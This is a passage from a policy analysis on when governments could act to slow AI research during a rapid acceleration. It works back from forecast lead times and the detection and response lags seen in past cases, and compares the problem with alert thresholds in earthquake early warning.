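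A cap or a waiting period applies all the time, so companies have no threshold to reach early or stay just below, and no one has to detect an acceleration before acting. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a related objection to rules that halt a company only when it can't show that its next model is safe. Such a rule starts to slow a company near the danger point, and the slowdown may take longer than planned. Auditors would also face heavy pressure to approve. A cap is easier to enforce, though a company could still relabel capability research as safety research.

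The most ambitious remedy is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2026. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a joint US-Chinese pause of a couple of years in frontier research, with elaborate checks against cheating, while existing AI continues to spread through the economy. Semafor praises the economics but compares the politics to a fairy tale. The plan puts the international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but by August Lifland and colleagues thought it might be better to begin with domestic regulation. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

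Under a joint pause, a company's lead would no longer limit how cautious it could be, and two more years would far exceed all the time the companies gave up voluntarily in 2026. But the governments themselves would then face the detection lag. If one side secretly resumed research and the other took 95 days to find out, as Australia did with the Medicare breach, that side would gain about three months, which is 15 months of progress at five times the old pace.

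## Working backwards: where a warning threshold would have to sit

A government can find its latest workable warning threshold by starting at the endpoint and subtracting its two lags. The result depends on which forecast it uses, because forecasters measure lead time from different milestones and to different events.

### Which lead times can be compared

| Forecast | Start | Endpoint | Clock | Central lead time |
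|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023), whole economy | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Calendar | 2.9 years |
| Davidson (2023), AI research | AI could do 20% of research tasks | AI could do all of them | Calendar | 4.3 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Calendar, converted from research years | About 4 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Calendar, converted from research years | 13 months |
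| Lifland (December 2025) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Calendar | Between 1 and 3 years |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation | Software progress at ten times today's pace | Calendar | 17 months |
| Forethought | Full automation | None fixed | Years of progress per calendar year | None given; about a 60% chance of three years' progress in one |

The two forecasts that run from automated coding to superintelligence are the fairest to compare, although the automated coder is a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder. Davidson's research interval and Kokotajlo and Lifland's first gap both end at about full automation, but Davidson's is 13 times longer, mainly because it starts much earlier.

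Two forecasts can still give different lead times when measured to the same endpoint. In the AI 2027 forecast, software progress reaches ten times its human-only pace about three months after the superhuman coder, before full automation. In the 17-month calculation, it reaches ten times today's pace well over a year after full automation. The AI 2027 forecast assumes that AI has already made progress five times faster when the superhuman coder arrives, while the 17-month calculation starts from today's pace.

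Milestone names can also mislead. Forethought starts its simulation at full automation, but it thinks the system it has in mind is probably closer to the superhuman coder than to the superhuman AI researcher. A government that averaged the last column of the table would therefore be combining figures that don't measure the same thing.

### Lags taken from the recorded cases

| | Low | Middle | High |
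|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Response lag | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months |

The low estimate of detection lag comes from METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which took five to ten weeks to reach METR's public chart. This estimate assumes that evaluators already have access to the model and that their test can still measure it. The middle estimate is the 95 days Australia took to learn of the Medicare breach and accept it. The lag for Anthropic's own threshold was similar, at almost four months between the July models that may have crossed it and the company's announcement.

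Anthropic's last two risk reports were six months apart. If a company crossed a threshold just after publishing one report, officials who relied on those reports would not learn of it until the next one. One OpenAI incident stayed undisclosed for even longer, about 11 months.

The low response lag is an assumption, because no government has used prepared powers to slow AI research. Britain can issue emergency regulations within a day, but companies would need some time to comply. The middle value is the 90 days that President Biden gave officials in 2023 to put a reporting requirement in place under an existing law. Companies only had to report information under that requirement, so an order to slow research could well take longer. California's SB 53 took 12 months from proposal to effect, and New York's law will have taken almost 22, so the high value corresponds to a fairly quick statute.

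A total of 12 months is also worth testing, because a government that learned of the crossing immediately and then legislated at California's pace would need that long.

### The latest workable threshold

The feedback equation gives the time between any two paces as T × (1/m1 − 1/m2), where T is about 19 months and m is the pace as a multiple of the starting pace. Setting this time equal to the total lag and rearranging gives the latest threshold:

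1/m1 = 1/m2 + total lag ÷ T

With a total lag of six months and an endpoint of ten times the starting pace, 1/m1 = 0.1 + 6/19 = 0.42, so the warning threshold can be no later than m1 = 2.4 times the starting pace.

T is uncertain, so the next table also gives results for two other values. Forethought assumes that software doubles every three months instead of every 4.5, which would reduce T to 12.7 months. If extra research labour helps less (a λ of 0.6 instead of 1.40, with the same r), T rises to 41 months.

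| Total lag | Latest threshold if T = 12.7 months | If T = 19 months | If T = 41 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 times the starting pace | 3.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | None after full automation | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 18 months | None after full automation | None after full automation | 1.9 times |

These numbers illustrate the method and are too uncertain to write into law. They also leave no margin, because each measure would take effect on the day progress became ten times faster. If a measure then needed three months to work, a government with a six-month lag would have to use nine months in the formula, and its threshold would fall from 2.4 times the starting pace to 1.7 times.

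A government that waits for a late threshold, such as the pace almost quadrupling, is relying on the part of the equation most likely to be wrong. With T at 19 months, the pace reaches ten times its starting level after 17 months and becomes infinite after 19. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and takes it as a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over earlier. If that factor slows progress before the tenfold point, there is more time than the table suggests.

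Current measurements are also too imprecise to show which of these thresholds has been crossed. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. That range includes both the 1.4 threshold for a 12-month lag and the 2.4 threshold for a six-month lag, so officials could not tell whether they still had time to legislate or were already too late to use even a faster power.

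A sudden jump at full automation would remove even these options. In Forethought's simulation, doubling the initial speed halves the length of the whole explosion. The median jump is eightfold, which would cut T to about 2.4 months. The formula would then give at most 2.4 months, however extreme the endpoint, so a three-month lag would leave no workable threshold after full automation. Weaker feedback would delay the tenfold point, but the government would still have missed most of the acceleration.

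### Planning for the fast cases

A threshold based on the median lead time is too late half the time. If the median lead time is 13 months and the government takes 13 months to act, there is a 50% chance of reaching the endpoint before the measure takes effect.

The median gap between the superhuman coder and full automation can be misleading, because there is no gap in 15% of Kokotajlo and Lifland's runs. The range from the professional forecasters they consulted also started at zero. A threshold at the superhuman coder therefore cannot guarantee any warning of full automation, however fast the government responds.

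To plan on a low percentile, the government first chooses an acceptable chance of being late. If it accepts a 10% chance, its total lag must be shorter than the lead time that only a tenth of futures fall below. The table applies this rule to four intervals and shows which of the lags used above (3, 6, 12 and 18 months) would fit.

| Threshold and endpoint | Median | 10th percentile | Longest lag that fits the median | Longest lag that fits the 10th percentile |
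|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of research tasks to all of them | 52 months | 19 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them | 35 months | 10 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 13 months | About 3 months | 12 months | 3 months, with nothing to spare |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 months | 0 | 3 months | None |

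The first two rows are from Davidson's simulations, and faster progress since 2023 has probably shortened both intervals. His personal estimate for the 10th percentile of the research interval was 12 months, which would be too short for the slowest government to respond.

Lifland's later forecast gives a similar result for automated coding. He put a 30% chance on superintelligence arriving within a year of the automated coder. If that probability is spread evenly over the year, there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within four months. Only a government with the three-month lag could use the automated coder as its threshold and still have a 90% chance of acting in time.

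Planners should not apply the same caution in full to every number. Suppose a lag has a 10% chance of exceeding its high value, and the lead time has a 10% chance of falling below its low one. If the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance of both happening. A government that subtracts one extreme value from the other is therefore planning for a rarer event than it may intend. The two might not be independent, though, since officials could also find a fast acceleration harder to believe.

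Setting the threshold this cautiously means acting on weaker evidence. In the table, only the threshold at 20% of research tasks leaves enough time to pass an ordinary law, but that milestone is hard to measure, and reaching it is weak evidence that automation will continue to 100%. It might also have been reached already, since Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, though Anthropic's measure differs from Davidson's.

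In the earlier example with invented probabilities, moving from the late signal to the early one raises the share of alarms that are false from 13% to 61%. A government that wants to be on time in nine futures out of ten may therefore have to act when acceleration is less likely than not.

### Moving the threshold or shortening the lags

An earlier threshold and a shorter lag both add usable lead time. The table compares the two gains in months, using the 19-month value of T for the thresholds and the recorded cases for the lags.

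| Change | Months gained |
|---|---|
| Move the threshold from five times the starting pace to three | 2.5 |
| Move it from three times to two | 3.2 |
| Move it from two times to 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Move it from 1.5 times back to full automation | 6.3 |
| Require companies to report within 15 days (Medicare case) | 0.5 |
| Place an evaluator inside the company who reports to the government (Medicare case) | Up to 1 |
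| Replace a law at California's pace with a prepared order that takes one month | 11 |

Preparing the order in advance gains more time than moving the threshold from a doubled pace to full automation, which adds 9.5 months. It also lets officials wait for better evidence, because cutting the total lag from 12 months to six moves the latest threshold from 1.4 times the starting pace to 2.4 times.

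Faster reporting saves little time by comparison, partly because it does little to shorten the time a company takes to notice something itself. But detection matters more once a prepared order exists. If detection takes three months and the response takes one, detection accounts for three quarters of the remaining delay.

The gains from moving the threshold also depend on T. Each of those moves gains about twice as much if T is 41 months, and a third less if T is 12.7 months. Cutting a month from either lag gains a month whatever T is, so shortening the lags is the safer choice for a government that doesn't know how strong the feedback will be. Shorter lags are not enough by themselves, because if there is no gap between the threshold and the acceleration, even an instant response comes too late to prevent it.

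A government could combine the two by using an early threshold to start the work that shortens the lags. For example, when one company automates its coding, the government could place evaluators and rehearse ordering a slowdown in research. It would issue the order only after measuring a rise in the pace of research. A false alarm at the first threshold would then waste a few salaries and some officials' time.

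### Lower alert levels in earthquake warning

Earthquake researchers have studied the same trade-off with far better data. Their systems detect an earthquake near its source and send alerts that can arrive before the strongest waves. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) calculate warning time much as usable lead time is calculated here, by subtracting the time needed to issue and deliver the alert from the arrival time of the waves. Minson, in *The Theoretical and Observational Limits of Earthquake Early Warning*, also subtracts the time people need to take precautions.

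Large and small earthquakes begin alike, so waiting to be certain that an earthquake is large leaves little time to warn people. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the fastest possible alerts for a system with no technical delays in *The limits of earthquake early warning*. To warn someone 65 kilometres away of strong shaking, the system must wait about 18 seconds to see that a magnitude 8 earthquake is developing, and the main waves arrive after about 19 seconds. An alert for light shaking can reach someone 100 kilometres away after about four seconds, roughly 25 seconds before the waves do.

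The cost is more false alarms. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, imagined a system that instantly knows an earthquake's final size and location. It still makes mistakes, because shaking varies by about a factor of two around the best prediction. For a user who suffers damage above a fairly high level of shaking, they found:

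| Probability of damage needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

The right threshold depends on how much damage an alert can prevent compared with the cost of acting on it. In one example from Minson and colleagues, strong earthquake shaking jams a printer's presses and causes $1,000 of damage. Stopping the presses costs $200, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a jam is above 20%. When preventable damage is 100 times the cost of acting, they found that responding at a 5% probability cut losses by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts were false. Waiting for a 50% probability cut losses by only 28%.

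In the invented AI example, the early signal gives a 39% probability of acceleration, so by the same rule a measure triggered by it must prevent at least 2.6 times as much harm as it costs. At the late signal's 87%, a ratio of 1.15 is enough. Measures with low costs can therefore have much earlier thresholds than those with high costs. For earthquakes, Men-Andrin Meier, who co-wrote the 2018 study, similarly recommends in a US Geological Survey article that people slow trains and put down saws before anyone knows how strong the shaking will be.

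Lowering the alert level doesn't help everyone. Marcou and colleagues simulated alerts for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023. Antakya would have received no alert at the highest of three alert levels, despite violent shaking. At either of the lower two, it would have had about 35 seconds' warning. Gaziantep, much closer to where the earthquake began, would have had about five seconds at all three levels. People typically need nine seconds to take cover, so only faster detection and delivery could have helped there. A large jump in AI capabilities at full automation would put a government in Gaziantep's position, because no later threshold would leave enough time to respond.

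The earthquake analogy fails because the evidence for AI is weaker. Minson and colleagues could use 480,000 years of simulated earthquakes, based on known faults and earthquake rates. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the 39% and 87% rest on invented rates of true and false alarms. The losses an earthquake warning system prevents over decades can also justify many false alerts, but a government might face only one acceleration and have no chance to correct a bad threshold afterwards.

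False alarms also do much more harm in AI policy. Someone who takes cover unnecessarily loses a few seconds and soon knows that nothing happened. A company that stops research could lose months, and officials might never learn whether the acceleration would have come. A company could also rush to finish a model before a threshold applied or keep its measured results just below it, whereas faults don't respond to the alert level.
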